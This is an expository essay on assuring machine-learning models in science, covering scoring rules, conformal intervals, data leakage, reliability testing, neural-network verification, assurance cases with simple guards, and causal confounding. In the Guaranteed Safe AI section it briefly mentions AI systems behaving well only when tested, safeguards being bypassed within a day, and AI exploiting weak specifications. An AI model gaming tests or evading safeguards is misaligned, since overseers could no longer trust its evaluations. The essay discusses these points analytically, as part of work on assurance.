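Grosso and colleagues partly agree that nobody needs to know why a model works. Once physicists have thoroughly validated a jet classifier, they can use its decisions without explaining each one. But when a model flags an unexpected excess of events, physicists want to know what is unusual about the events, even if the excess is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the cause could be new physics or a badly modelled detector.

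### Scoring a probability

Weather services have scored forecasts in public for longer than anyone else, and they do it continuously. The simplest check is calibration, which to forecasters means that events happen as often as predicted. If it rains on only 50 of 100 days with a forecast 70% chance of rain, the forecasts were overconfident.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days in every 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster is equally well calibrated and much more useful. She says "60%" on 40 of the 100 days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says "10%" on the other 60, and it rains on 6.

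The Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950, captures the difference. For each day, take the forecast probability p, subtract 1 if it rained or 0 if it stayed dry, and square the result. The score is the average over all days, and lower is better. For the first forecaster it is

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

and the same calculation for the second gives 0.15.

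*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), another of the VERaiPHY reviews, explains why the choice of score matters. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose the second forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 60%. If she says so, her expected Brier score is 0.24. It worsens to 0.33 if she exaggerates to 90%, and to 0.25 if she hedges at 50%. Now suppose her employer scores her by the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. Saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.48, while saying 100% gives 0.40. She would do better by claiming a certainty she does not have, and a developer who trained a model on that score would push the model toward the same overconfidence.

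A model can have a good average score and still fail in a way that matters. If one lorry in 10,000 carries a radioactive source, a model that gives every lorry a probability of zero misses every source but has an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

### Scoring an interval

Many scientific predictions give a range for a quantity, and coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range. If an engineer gives 90% intervals for the pressure in a well on 200 days, about 180 of the measurements should fall inside them. In *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) give the example of 90% intervals that contain only 60% of the measurements. They would recalibrate such a model and reassess the risk of exceeding the pressure limit before letting anyone operate a site with it.

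Coverage is as easy to game as calibration. A forecaster could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and one that cannot contain the outcome on the tenth. Haußmann and colleagues also warn that correct coverage does not show that a model is right. A wrong model can achieve it if its intervals are wide enough to contain the outcomes despite its errors.

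It also matters which quantity the interval is for. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) describes researchers who calculate uncertainty for one quantity and then use it for another. In the bowling-ball example, an interval that reliably contains the next measured drop time has to allow for the timing error on that drop. An experimenter can estimate g much more precisely by averaging many drops, so g needs a separate interval. Trivedi and Nord see the same confusion in published work, for instance when researchers train several networks on molecular data and report the spread of the networks' predictions as the uncertainty, without checking how often the true value falls within that spread.

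### An interval from ninety-nine errors

Split conformal prediction is a way of putting an interval with known coverage around the output of any model, however opaque. For a 90% interval, the steps are:

1. Set aside 99 cases at random, and train the model on the rest.
2. Choose a measure of error. For a predicted quantity, the size of the gap between prediction and measurement will do.
3. Run the model on the 99 cases and calculate their errors.
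4. Sort the errors and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.4.
5. For each new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus 0.4.

The proof is by counting. The new case also has an error, as yet unknown, which brings the total to 100. If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th (largest). The interval contains the true value whenever the rank is 90th or lower, which has a 90 in 100 chance of happening. The argument holds for any model and any shape of error distribution, although a bad model will produce a wide interval.

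With N held-out errors and a target coverage of 1 − δ, the interval's half-width is the error whose rank is (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A 99.9% interval therefore needs at least 999 held-out cases. With fewer, the required rank exceeds N, and only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 held-out cases and over new cases. For the set an engineer draws, the true coverage will usually be between about 84% and 95%. Coverage can also vary among new cases. Suppose a reactor spends 80% of its operating hours at ordinary temperatures and 20% at high ones. An interval that always contains the true value at ordinary temperatures, but only half the time at high ones, still has 90% coverage overall. Haußmann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the stated coverage for every possible input without further assumptions. An engineer can run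 the five steps separately for ordinary and high temperatures, but then needs enough held-out cases of each.

### When the new case is of a different kind

"Of the same kind" means that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, that is, every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but cases from a changing process generally don't.

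The analyst's straight-line fit to the drop times from the tower shows what happens when the condition fails. With 99 held-out drops from between 10 and 50 metres, timed to the same precision, the conformal half-width is about 0.2 seconds. For new drops from those heights, the interval contains nine in ten of the measured times, even though the line is the wrong law. At 100 metres the line is off by more than 0.9 seconds, so the interval contains almost none of the measured times, and the analyst could not have discovered this from the 99 held-out errors.

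Haußmann and colleagues ran a similar test with a curve and four ways of estimating uncertainty, one of them conformal. All four had close to the stated coverage inside the range of the training data, but none did when the test included points outside that range. Outside the range, the width of each interval came from the method's assumptions.

Reweighting, a method that Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), can correct some of this problem. In the reactor example, the engineer might have 100 held-out cases, 80 ordinary and 20 hot, with larger errors in the hot ones. An interval that covers 90 of the 100 includes all 80 ordinary cases and the 10 hot ones with the smallest errors. If the operators then start running the reactor hot half the time, coverage falls to 75%, because the interval still covers every ordinary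 case but only half of the hot ones.

To allow for the new mix, the engineer gives each hot case a weight of 2.5 (50% of future cases divided by 20% of the held-out ones) and each ordinary case a weight of 0.625. The 80 ordinary cases now have a total weight of 50, as do the 20 hot ones. To reach a weight of 90, the interval must widen to cover 16 of the hot cases instead of 10. Coverage then returns to 90%, leaving aside a small correction for the new case.

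Reweighting works here because only the mix of inputs changed, and the engineer had some hot cases to reweight and knew how common they would be. If every held-out drop was from 50 metres or less, reweighting them can't represent a drop from 100 metres, and a correctly weighted interval would be infinitely wide. Reweighting also can't help if the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. When Morrow and colleagues tried their wildfire surrogate on a different level of drought, the same inputs led to different smoke, so no choice of weights on the old fires would have corrected its intervals.

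Trivedi and Nord therefore consider it insufficient to measure coverage only on data like the training data, and recommend also measuring it under deliberate shifts. A supporter of the view can accept this, since it is still a test of predictive accuracy, but it requires guessing which shifts will occur.

### Scores that were not honest

The case for accuracy depends on sound scoring, and two surveys suggest that published scores are often too high. One concerns data leakage, in which information about the test cases is used in training. A developer might have 1,000 snapshots from 20 fires and hold back 100 at random for testing. Nearly all of these would have a close neighbour in the training set, taken minutes earlier in the same fire, and the model could score well by memorising those neighbours. Morrow and colleagues avoided this by holding back whole fires.

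*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. A later update raised the count to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't measure how common leakage is, because they include only papers in which somebody looked for it and found it. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined papers reporting that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Once they removed the leakage, the advantage disappeared. In 2024 they and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that asks authors, among other things, to show that their training and test data are separate.

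The other survey, which Jakeman and colleagues cite on weak baselines, is Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim's *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations* (2024). They found that 60 of 76 papers that reported a win for a learned solver had compared it with a weak baseline, meaning a standard method that is too easy to beat. They propose comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and choosing an efficient standard method.

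Convergence rates show how much the first rule matters. Suppose a learned solver has an error of 1%, and its developer times it against a second-order code running on a grid fine enough for an error of 0.01%. The second-order code could reach 1% on a grid ten times coarser in each of two spatial dimensions and time. That would take a thousandth of the work, so a reported thousandfold speed-up could come entirely from the choice of grid.

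The statistician Bradley Efron had predicted this problem in his comment on Breiman's paper. He gave the rule that "new methods always look better than old ones", and noted that it is easy to put less effort into tuning "the dull old standard" than the exciting new method.

Neither survey refutes the view that accuracy is enough, since leakage and weak baselines are faults in the scoring. But both show why it matters to score forecasts made before the outcome is known. When a model forecasts tomorrow's rainfall, the answer can hardly be in its training data. Retrospective tests on stored data, which supply most of the accuracy figures in scientific papers, lack this protection.

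### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose an inspector hides a shielded source in a lorry ten times, and the detection model finds it every time. If the model misses a fraction p of such sources, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5% when p is 26%. Ten perfect trials therefore rule out only miss rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

The bound for n trials is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is large.

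| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or one in a thousand |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in ten thousand |

If exactly one trial fails, bounding the failure rate at one in a thousand takes about 4,700 trials instead of about 3,000. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand readings of the same ten lorries would not be independent, and 3,000 trials with unshielded sources would not resemble real use if smugglers use shielding.

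Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this kind of reasoning to software that runs continuously. US aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. The number sounds extravagant, but over 30 years it would still leave a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a chance of about one in ten of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor could conclude from a test without failures, and found that for someone who starts with no opinion about the software,

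probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours already completed without failure. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would need to watch a billion hours first, or about 114,000 years.

The usual reply is that assessors already know how the developers worked and how earlier versions performed, and that this knowledge should reduce the number of tests. The calculation can include it. In the simplest form, prior evidence counts as b hours of successful operation, so b + t₀ replaces t₀ in the formula. The same arithmetic applies to separate trials. If earlier evidence about a detection model is equivalent to 2,000 successful trials, only about 1,000 more are needed for a bound of one in a thousand.

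Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but doubt that it helps much. Suppose an assessor wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours. The prior evidence must be equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free operation, so the assessor has to believe almost the whole claim before the test starts. A good record in earlier projects does not justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success in the eleventh is 11 in 12. This figure also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

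The reply therefore works for modest targets, where prior evidence and new tests are of comparable size, but not for extreme ones. It is harder to apply to learned models, because developers often retrain them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that after any repair to a program, an assessor needs a long run without failures to be confident that the repair did not introduce a new fault. Retraining may change a network's behaviour on every input, so it is hard to know how many of the old model's successes should count as evidence for the new one.

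Engineers can also design a system so that it does not depend on one extremely reliable part. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume a failure probability below one in ten thousand for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate protection. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a later method, in which the system's structure lets the assessor use simple arithmetic. Suppose 3,000 trials support a failure rate of one in a thousand for a learned controller. The engineers back it up with a shutdown mechanism so simple that experts see only a 1% chance that its design contains any fault. If their doubts about the two parts are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole system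 would take about 300,000 successful trials.

The 1% has to come from analysing the mechanism, because no finite number of tests can show that a design is free of faults. The method also requires a backup that can detect danger without solving the original problem. A temperature limit can do this for a reactor, but it is harder to think of a simple device that would detect every shielded source the detection model had missed.

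### Millions of outcomes or a handful

The view that measured accuracy is enough suits weather forecasting unusually well. Weather services can check their forecasts against millions of outcomes a day from thousands of places, and the forecast does not alter the weather. The same routine scoring works for both physics-based and learned forecasts. Menke and colleagues contrast this with underground carbon storage, geothermal energy and hydrogen storage, where there are only a handful of outcomes, which arrive slowly and are hard to interpret. If an operator stops pumping because a model warns of an earthquake, nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

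The stakes are also higher than in a rain forecast. In 2017, fluid injection for a geothermal project triggered a magnitude 5.5 earthquake at Pohang, South Korea. If a company had completed six comparable storage sites without a leak, that record would rule out only leak rates above about 39%.

Some underground forecasts can be scored within a few years. Operators who store hydrogen for the winter fill and empty the rock in seasonal cycles, and Menke and colleagues propose scoring, at the end of each cycle, the forecast of how much gas can be withdrawn. But 20 years of annual cycles would give only 20 outcomes, all from the same rock. Even if the cycles were independent, a model with true 90% coverage would have about a 13% chance of its intervals containing 16 or fewer of those outcomes, so it would be hard to distinguish from a model with 80% coverage.

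Laboratory experiments can supply some of the missing outcomes. In the FluidFlower study, several groups used simulations to forecast a physical carbon-storage experiment without seeing its result. Each group gave a range meant to contain the result with 80% probability. Menke and colleagues report that for most of the requested quantities, groups gave ranges that did not overlap. When two ranges do not overlap, at most one can contain the measurement, so some of the groups must have been overconfident. This supports scoring forecasts in advance, whatever kind of model produced them, because a group looking only at its own simulation would have had no reason to doubt its range.

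Menke and colleagues accept that nobody can score forecasts of carbon dioxide containment over decades to centuries on the timescale of research. They instead ask forecasters to state bounds now, with clear criteria for what would prove them wrong. Gas spreading outside the bounds within five years would count against the model, though five years inside them would be weak evidence about the next five hundred.

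## The view that assurance needs proof or a structured argument

A detector that has passed 3,000 trials may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Specialists in safety-critical systems address this by proving that a system has a property for every input in a stated set, or by writing out the whole argument for relying on the system so that critics can challenge each step. Many do both, because a proof usually supports only one step of the argument.

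### Proving a property of a small network

Many neural networks consist mainly of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A very small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose an engineer needs to know that y is never negative. Testing a million random inputs would find no failure, but it would not prove that none exists.

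The simplest method of proof is to follow the range of each quantity through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first gives y ≥ −1. This bound is true but too weak to be useful, because it allows the first term to be 0 while the second is 1, which would need x₁ to be both 0 and 1.

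The engineer can do better by keeping the formulas. The first ReLU has no effect, because the sum is never negative. The second has a bend in it, but for any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing the second ReLU with that line gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

which is at least −1/2. That is closer, but still not enough.

Splitting the inputs into two cases at the second ReLU's bend completes the proof. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU also has no effect, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ is less than x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero, and y = x₁ + x₂. These cases cover every input, and y cannot be negative in either.

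A weak bound can fail to prove a property that is true, so the engineer needs a counterexample to show that the property is false. If the requirement had been that y is always at least 0.1, the input x₁ = x₂ = 0 would have refuted it, since y is then 0.

### Why the cost grows

Most of the best verifiers automate these steps in a method called branch and bound. The program first computes a quick bound with straight lines. If the bound is too weak, it splits the problem in two, using the sign of a ReLU's input where both signs are possible, or dividing the range of one network input. It then bounds each half, discards any part it has proved and keeps splitting the rest, while also searching for counterexamples. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

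Each ReLU whose input has an unsettled sign can double the number of cases. Ten give up to 1,024 cases, and fifty can give more than 10¹⁵. A good bound can settle many cases at once, so a verifier seldom has to check them all. Difficulty depends less on network size than on how many signs are unsettled and how loose the straight-line bounds are. A wider range of inputs makes both worse. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify because they also multiply computed quantities together and use smooth curves, which splitting into cases never makes exactly straight.

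### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how thirteen tools performed on 3,373 tasks in the main track. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, often a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five sets of tasks show that a network's size is a poor predictor of how difficult a task is.

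| Network | Parameters | Tasks settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Power-grid scheduling | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first posed the collision-avoidance tasks, some took days to settle and others never finished. Three verification tools now settle all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per task. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos designed the power-grid tasks, in which a neural network predicts how much each generator should produce and the verifier checks that the worst violation of voltage or line-capacity limits is tolerable.

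The competition also included a set of image classifiers that were hard to verify even though their developers had trained them to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 tasks based on these classifiers, although the designer had included 18 of the 60 because the same tool had earlier failed on them after 1,000 seconds. One of the classifiers is right on 83.5% of test photographs. For 66.0%, it is provably still right after any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in each pixel value. When the developers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Training a network for a wider guarantee can therefore make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

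Verifiers can also make mistakes, and eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong or unsupported. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT 94 and a new tool called Agate 955. Agate's developer blamed its poor result partly on a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. To catch false proofs, the competition includes some tasks with known answers, such as networks that encode logic puzzles. The vision-transformer tasks have no such safeguard, and the designers had filtered out those for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to expose. ACT, another tool, reported proofs for all 200 of these tasks, 77 more than the overall winner, although it settled only a quarter of the tasks on another set of image classifiers.

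### Arguing the whole case

Most of the image-classifier proofs establish robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that users need accuracy, and that a robust network can still give wrong answers. They want developers to present proofs and tests within an assurance case.

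An assurance case starts from a top claim, such as "this aircraft will stay inside its permitted airspace". The argument breaks this down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a test, a proof or an inspection. A defeater is a reason to doubt one of the steps, such as a test that used a newer sensor than the one in service. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case strong if it is indefeasible, meaning its developers have answered every credible defeater and new information is unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

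Such a case can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that prior evidence could do much to support extreme claims, but Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about conventional software. If a careful study of the design justifies 95% confidence that it contains no faults, then n hours of operation without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. If an aircraft maker expects 100,000 hours of flying in the first year of service, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and the first year's record then supports a prediction for the second. The maker doesn't have to establish the reliability of the whole fleet over its lifetime before the first flight. The estimated risk is somewhat higher for early passengers, and the calculation assumes that conditions stay the same.

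The 95% has to come from understanding how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of fitted weights. They therefore prefer to rely on a simple guard that engineers can fully analyse. The guard monitors the learned component while it runs and overrides it if necessary. For instance, a neural network can fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position and takes over if it is about to leave its permitted airspace.

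This only works if the guard can detect the danger without relying on machine learning itself. A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, and nobody knows how to do that reliably with conventional software. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same perception software would have had the same faulty information.

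Two different learned detectors might help, but some scenes are hard for any detector, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to show that the detectors fail independently. They suggest changing the task where possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track. Many laboratory machines already have this advantage, since an ordinary thermometer or pressure gauge can measure the hazard directly.

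### A furnace with a learned controller

A hypothetical facility heats samples of reactor materials in a furnace whose chamber may crack above 900°C. A learned controller sets the heater power, and a separate guard cuts the power when a thermometer shows 860°C.

The engineers found the figure of 860 by working backwards. The thermometer may read 10°C too low. At full power the chamber warms by at most 5°C per second, and the guard may take 2 seconds to act, which adds another 10°C. Heat stored in the element can then add 20°C after the power goes off. In the worst case the chamber reaches

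860 + 10 + (5 × 2) + 20 = 900°C

The top claim of this part of the assurance case is that the chamber never exceeds 900°C, whatever power the controller requests. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermometer reads at most 10°C low | Comparison with a reference instrument | It may work loose | Add a second thermometer, and let either one trigger the guard |
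| The chamber warms by at most 5°C per second | Runs at full power with a sample inside | An empty chamber may warm faster | Repeat the runs with the chamber empty |
| The guard cuts the power within 2 seconds | Timed tests | The relay's contacts may weld shut | Put two relays in series, and test both before every run |
| Stored heat adds at most 20°C | Measurements after shutdown | The cooling may fail at the same moment | Repeat the measurements with the cooling off |
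| The controller cannot change the guard's settings | Inspection of the wiring | A later upgrade may connect the two | Set the limit with a switch in a locked cabinet |

Answering a defeater can change the design. If the empty chamber turns out to warm by 8°C per second, the two-second delay adds 16°C, and the engineers must lower the guard's limit to 854°C.

Nothing in the table depends on how the controller works, so the facility can retrain it without revising this part of the case. But the case does not show that the controller works well. A poor one might trigger the guard every hour and ruin each experiment. Proof about the network is useful here. The engineers might prove that the controller requests less than a tenth of full power at every reading above 840°C, which should make shutdowns rarer. Even if a bug in the verifier makes the proof wrong, the guard still protects the chamber.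 Bloomfield and Rushby also see value in monitoring weaker claims during operation. The facility could log each time the chamber passes 850°C, and a rising count would be a sign of trouble before the guard had to act.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes reasoning in this way about much more powerful AI systems, including ones that might outsmart their testers. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least an upper limit on the probability of harm, and anyone can audit the result. In the furnace example, the warming rates are the world model, the 900°C limit is the specification, and the sum serves as the verifier.

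The requirements are much harder to meet in settings other than a furnace. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the dangers. If nobody knows how likely the alternatives are, the verifier may have to use a set of models rather than one. The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide this degree of confidence. OpenAI's testers studied ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They cite bridges as a precedent. In the 1870s, a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but bridge builders could test steel and measure loads, and no equally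 well-tested theory explains how an AI system's actions affect a society. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative.

The main attempt to carry it out is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the search for a team to develop the machine learning. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

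Ammann, the new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA had moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. It had also stopped counting on timely international agreement about gatekeepers, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. One idea is a formally verified firewall for the internet links that connect power grids and water systems. The funding for tools was fully committed, but some of the money for applications was not. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the team still had to turn its tools into open, usable infrastructure. By late 2026, the programme had therefore delivered mostly theory and tools in development, and AI that balances a grid under a guarantee remained a goal.

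Some of the pieces do exist. The programme is interested in neural certificates, which are learned functions that guarantee a property of a system if they pass a check. One example is a function that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If a controller always makes the function's value fall, the system must settle down. Finding such a function is hard, but checking it is much easier, so engineers can leave the search to an AI system they do not trust. The drone tasks in the 2026 competition were checks of this kind.

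### What the proof is about

In those drone tasks, α,β-CROWN proved 68 properties and refuted 12. To keep the problem manageable, the designers had replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs therefore apply to a drone that flies exactly as that network predicts, and validation is needed to check whether a real drone does. The designers of the power-grid tasks similarly acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly match physical laws.

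The main objection to relying on proof is that a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from a specification and a model of the world, and either of them may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the assumptions about a system's environment as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering process. Proofs can also miss errors in the connection between the environment and a network. Slides from the Topos Institute divide a proof about a complete system into three parts, about the environment, the network, and the embedding that connects them. The embedding translates physical quantities into the numbers the network receives, for example a furnace temperature of 860°C into 0.86. The slides list interactive proof assistants as the tool for the environment but put question marks beside the embedding. If a programmer scales the temperature wrongly, the furnace may overheat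 even if the proofs about the furnace and the network are both correct.

Supporters of proof reply that it at least makes the assumptions visible. Ammann accepts that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, and wants people to focus their checking on those. She also proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model and raise an alarm when they don't match.

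The reply is convincing for the furnace, where the assumptions fit in one table and a technician can measure each one. It is much less convincing for the detector at the border, because a proof that the detector finds every shielded source would need a model of every way a smuggler might shield one, and nobody knows all of those ways. For the fusion capsule, the world model would be the physics simulation itself, which is in doubt for designs unlike any yet fired. In both cases a proof could still rule out some errors, such as a software fault that silences the detector's alarm.

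### When machines write the proofs

Until recently, proof took too much effort for most projects. In *AI based Formal Specification for Scientific Security*, a 2021 position paper from Sandia, Evans, Pollard and colleagues wrote that most scientific computing teams still could not verify their programs, because these had become too complex for one person to understand. They hoped AI would help write the specifications.

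AI has since made the proofs themselves much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with a company called Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled programs from 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of verification that used to take experts years. The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

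Some of the new work is close to scientific computing. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is translating the low-level language of Nvidia's chips into a proof assistant to prove programs for those chips correct. Large simulations often run on such chips, and programmers constantly rewrite the innermost loops for speed. A proof that the new loop matches the old one covers every input, including those that no manufactured solution tests.

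For scientific code, however, "matches" needs a careful definition, because computers round their results. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. A faster program that adds the same numbers in a different order may therefore give a different answer without containing a mistake. The specification has to state how large a difference is acceptable for the result's intended use. The proof also doesn't show that the physics is right, so a verified program for the falling bowling ball would still be wrong about a basketball.

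Reading the specification becomes more important when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose an engineer asks an AI model to write the furnace's guard, with a proof that it cuts the power whenever the thermometer shows 860°C or more. A program that never switches the heater on satisfies this specification, so the engineer also has to specify when the power should stay on. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for AI systems to exploit than feedback from ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the property as written, but the checker can't check whether the engineer wrote down the right property.

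Guards may benefit soonest, as they are small and have specifications that a person can read in full. Verifiers are larger, and AI has begun to write those too. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 tasks, and the judges recorded no wrong answers. Even a verifier with a good test record like this can have rare failures that no test has revealed. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output its proofs in a form that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

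## The view that trustworthy prediction needs a causal model

A proof about a controller depends on a model of what will happen when the controller acts, and most decisions in a laboratory depend on a model of this kind, even if nobody has written it down. The director of the laser facility may know how often high-energy shots have succeeded, but needs to know whether raising the energy of the next shot would make success more likely. Researchers in causal inference argue that even a long record of past shots may not be enough to answer this, because somebody chose the energy of each shot for a reason.

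In their terms, the director needs a prediction about an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. Most learned models predict from observation, meaning the values that variables happened to take. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the theory behind this distinction, and Pearl (2018) describes seven tasks that systems cannot do if they learn only which things occur together. A recent position paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), urges developers to shift attention "from observational to interventional accuracy". David Cox's question about medical X-rays also concerned an intervention, because no held-out data could show the effect of a cut that nobody had yet made.

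### Two hundred laser shots

Suppose the facility has fired 200 shots, half with good capsules and half with poor ones. High-energy shots wear out the optics, so the operators mostly saved them for good capsules.

| Capsule | Energy | Shots | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Good | Low | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Poor | High | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Poor | Low | 80 | 8 | 10% |

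Overall, 52% of the high-energy shots and 18% of the low-energy shots succeeded, a gap of 34 percentage points. But for capsules of either quality, high energy raises the success rate by only 10 points. The rest of the gap comes from the high-energy shots mostly having good capsules. Capsule quality is a confounder, a common cause of the energy and the outcome.

To find out what would happen if the facility fired every capsule at high energy, an analyst can weight the two high-energy success rates by the share of each quality among all the capsules:

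0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The same sum for low energy gives 30%, so the effect of raising the energy is 10 points.

Suppose a developer trains a model on this log but leaves out capsule quality. The model learns to forecast 52% for high energy and 18% for low. These forecasts are well calibrated on held-out shots from the same log, and no other forecasts based on energy alone have a better expected Brier score. Taking the rates in the table as exact, that score is 0.199. The right answers to the director's question, 40% and 30%, would score worse as forecasts, at 0.213. The model can therefore pass every held-out test and still overstate the effect of raising the energy, giving 34 percentage points instead of 10.

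More shots of the same kind would not bring the 34-point gap closer to the true effect of 10 points. With 200 shots, the gap has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the interval already excludes the true effect. Two thousand shots would narrow the interval around the same wrong number. The adjusted estimate is noisier, at 10 points give or take 15, so we can't establish from this log that raising the energy helps at all. But the adjusted estimate gets closer to the true effect as shots accumulate.

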